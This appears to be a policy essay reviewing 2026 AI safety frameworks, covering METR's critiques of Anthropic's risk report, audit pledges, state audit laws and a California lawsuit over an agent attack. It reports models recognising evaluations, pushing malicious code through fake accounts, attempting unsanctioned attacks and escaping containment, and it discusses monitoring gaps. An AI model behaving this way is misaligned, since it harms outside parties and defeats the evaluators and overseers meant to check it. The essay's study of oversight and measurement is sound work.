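Newer models have behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about why. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the reason could be better training or the models recognising when they are being tested. If the models are recognising tests, good test results are weak evidence of how they behave elsewhere. The improvement is also not general. AISI reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

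### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's framework requires the company to publish regular assessments of how dangerous its models are. The misalignment section of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) resembles a safety case. It argues that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that the misalignment Anthropic knows about would do little harm, and that severe misalignment the company doesn't know about is very unlikely. It adds that safeguards, including the containment of agents during evaluations, would probably stop most of what remained.

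On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on the company's safeguards or alignment training. Risk may be low even with unreliable safeguards, as long as the models aren't capable of causing serious harm.

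They found the rest of the argument much weaker. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A safety argument based on a model's limited abilities holds only until a more capable model arrives, and evaluators already find those limits hard to measure. When METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 before its release, it ran 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgement partly on the trend from earlier models and on a small amount of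 information from Anthropic.

The same problem affects Anthropic's assessment of whether its models could speed up AI research dangerously. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR (2026) had also accepted the conclusion of Anthropic's previous report, in May, but found that the evidence did not establish it. These reservations are the more useful part of each review, and a reader who checked only whether METR agreed would have missed them.

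The risk report revealed some failures. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security blogger, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the software that screens for chemical and biological misuse. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* also lists a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without restrictions or monitoring. Without a duty to publish, outsiders might never have heard of either failure. This is some of the best evidence from 2026 in favour of frameworks, although both failures happened while a framework was in force.

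### How independent is METR?

The October review was fairly lightweight. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or vetoed its publication. It redacted nothing, and METR says no conclusion changed during that process.

METR had far more access for its work on AI research, but could publish less of what it learned. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could state its overall conclusions about risk freely, but readers have to take much of the reasoning behind them on trust.

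On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six staff from the evaluator METR nearly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk team has. Akinai (2026) reported for the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun that Anthropic will have no veto over the risk analysis they publish. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared such evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

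In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges doubts that people with such ties would qualify as independent under the rules for accountants. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff, and points out that Anthropic could withdraw whatever authority it has given METR.

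The last objection seems the strongest to me-

 a bank cannot send its supervisors home. METR has shown that it will publish criticism of Anthropic, but it cannot make the company act on it.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to slowing down or stopping on its own if it could not show the risks were under control. The third version, from February 2026, removed that commitment. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an exchange about it between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, a critic who campaigns on AI safety.

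Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. It also fits his wider "race to the top" strategy, in which Anthropic aims to raise the industry's standard by showing that a company can build AI responsibly. He says this works much better if the company is at the frontier, and a company that stopped alone would lose that position. As evidence of good faith, he lists safety decisions that cost Anthropic money, such as delaying a model and applying strict biological safeguards.

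Calvin lists the change among several signs that Anthropic is racing, along with its enormous purchases of computing power and its use of AI to speed up its own research. He also objects to a second, weaker framework that the company wrote to supplement the first, saying the second has no binding rules on using models internally. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic has made real sacrifices, but replies that even the best available company can fall short of what the situation requires.

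Both sides have a point. A pause by one company may achieve little if its rivals carry on, and a promise that the company would break under pressure is falsely reassuring. But a threshold matters less if the company doesn't have to do anything when a model crosses it. This is a practical concern because METR found that the July models may have crossed one. Anthropic had also revised its threshold for automated AI research since its previous report. The company's newer commitment to admit outside evaluators would help people find out when a model crosses a threshold, but it wouldn't oblige anyone to stop.

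### Outside checks

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House on 29 September 2026. It contained four commitments but no dates, which followed in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) gives the timetable. By 31 December each company should have formed an internal safety team, hired an external auditor and announced a plan for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each should have set minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

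The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who has not yet examined anything.

The accord also does not define an auditor's qualifications, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) complains in *Schellman CEO*. An auditor might have helped design the controls under review, or agree to leave the biggest risks out of scope. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would benefit from rules that favour accredited assessors. Her complaint is still sound, because two companies could both keep the promise while commissioning audits of very different quality.

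A separate federal scheme has standards for testing the hacking abilities of frontier models, but they are classified, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell what a pass means, though there are good reasons not to publish a guide to dangerous tests.

Several states are trying to require audits or decide who may conduct them. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes four measures. The coalition is an advocacy group that contributed to the Illinois and California bills.

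| State | Measure | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | SB 315 | Requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, with rules on access, keeping records and publishing results |
| California | SB 813 | Asks a state agency to convene working groups on standards for auditors |
| California | AB 1405 | Creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone unregistered from auditing |
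| Virginia | HB 797 | Tells a state commission to recommend a way of licensing auditors |

Illinois has the strongest requirement, but its audits do not start until 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. So the White House's auditors will start work before most rules about auditors exist. Campus Technology's *California Governor Proposes Independent Watchdogs Within AI Safety System* (2026) reports that California's governor has also proposed giving independent organisations a formal role in evaluating developers' safety claims.

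California's existing law, SB 53, relies more on disclosure. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), explains that acting too early may entrench rules that don't work, while waiting for proof may mean the harm comes first. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own practices, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies powers to check what they say. The law has already inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois.

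Singer and colleagues support this approach but think California still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents. They also want it to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Some of the report's contributors have since joined Anthropic or OpenAI, which is relevant because the report makes a case for trusting companies first.

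The approach depends heavily on companies looking for their own failures. Anthropic did not discover its January incident until August, so a duty to report incidents promptly after discovery would have produced no report for seven months. A company that searched less thoroughly might never have found it.

### Was the harm foreseeable?

California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the attack on Hugging Face. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the allegation.

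The state can cite as evidence METR's pilot, which had studied misaligned agents inside OpenAI and three other companies months earlier, and AISI's test of whether agents can escape from closed environments, published in March. OpenAI could reply that these were general warnings, not predictions that hundreds of isolated agents would find a way to cooperate. A court might not require such an exact prediction if it decides that some kind of escape was likely enough to justify stronger containment.

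The case could affect how companies write their frameworks by strengthening the fear of liability, which Martelaro and colleagues' interviewees said already kept some organisations from looking for hazards. But failing to mention a hazard is a poor defence when others have described it publicly. A company would be safer if it recorded the hazard together with the precaution it took.

### What a fair comparison would need

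The incidents reveal gaps in particular precautions, but they can't show whether frameworks reduce harm overall. Nobody has published a comparison of outcomes with and without a framework. Incidents that good practice prevented leave little evidence, and all the large developers now have some kind of framework, so there is no obvious comparison group.

Comparing individual practices would be more realistic. Researchers could ask, for example, whether live monitoring reduces how often agents act outside a test. They would need common definitions, the number of runs each company carried out, and the number that went wrong.

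They would also need every company to search equally hard for incidents. Anthropic reported four incidents after scanning hundreds of millions of transcripts. A company that scanned none could report zero and appear safer. Mythos 5 also misbehaved about 16 times as often as the other models in AISI's test, so a difference between companies could come from their models rather than their frameworks.

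Detecting a reduction in rare incidents requires very large samples. In Anthropic's first review, agents went wrong in six of 141,006 runs. If a new practice halved that rate, researchers would need about 1.1 million runs with the practice and another 1.1 million without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. They would need even more if the runs were not independent, and several bad runs may share one misconfiguration.

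Simulations are far cheaper. If a model misbehaves in 21% of runs, as Mythos 5 did at AISI, about 190 runs with a practice and 190 without it would give the same chance of detecting that the practice halves the rate. AISI already has a simulated copy of its July test and could randomly assign runs to different instructions or forms of monitoring. The result might not apply to real systems if the models behave differently when they recognise a simulation.

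Evaluators could reduce that doubt by placing decoy organisations, which they fully control, outside the simulated network. An agent that attacked one would show that it was willing to leave the test, and nobody outside would be harmed.
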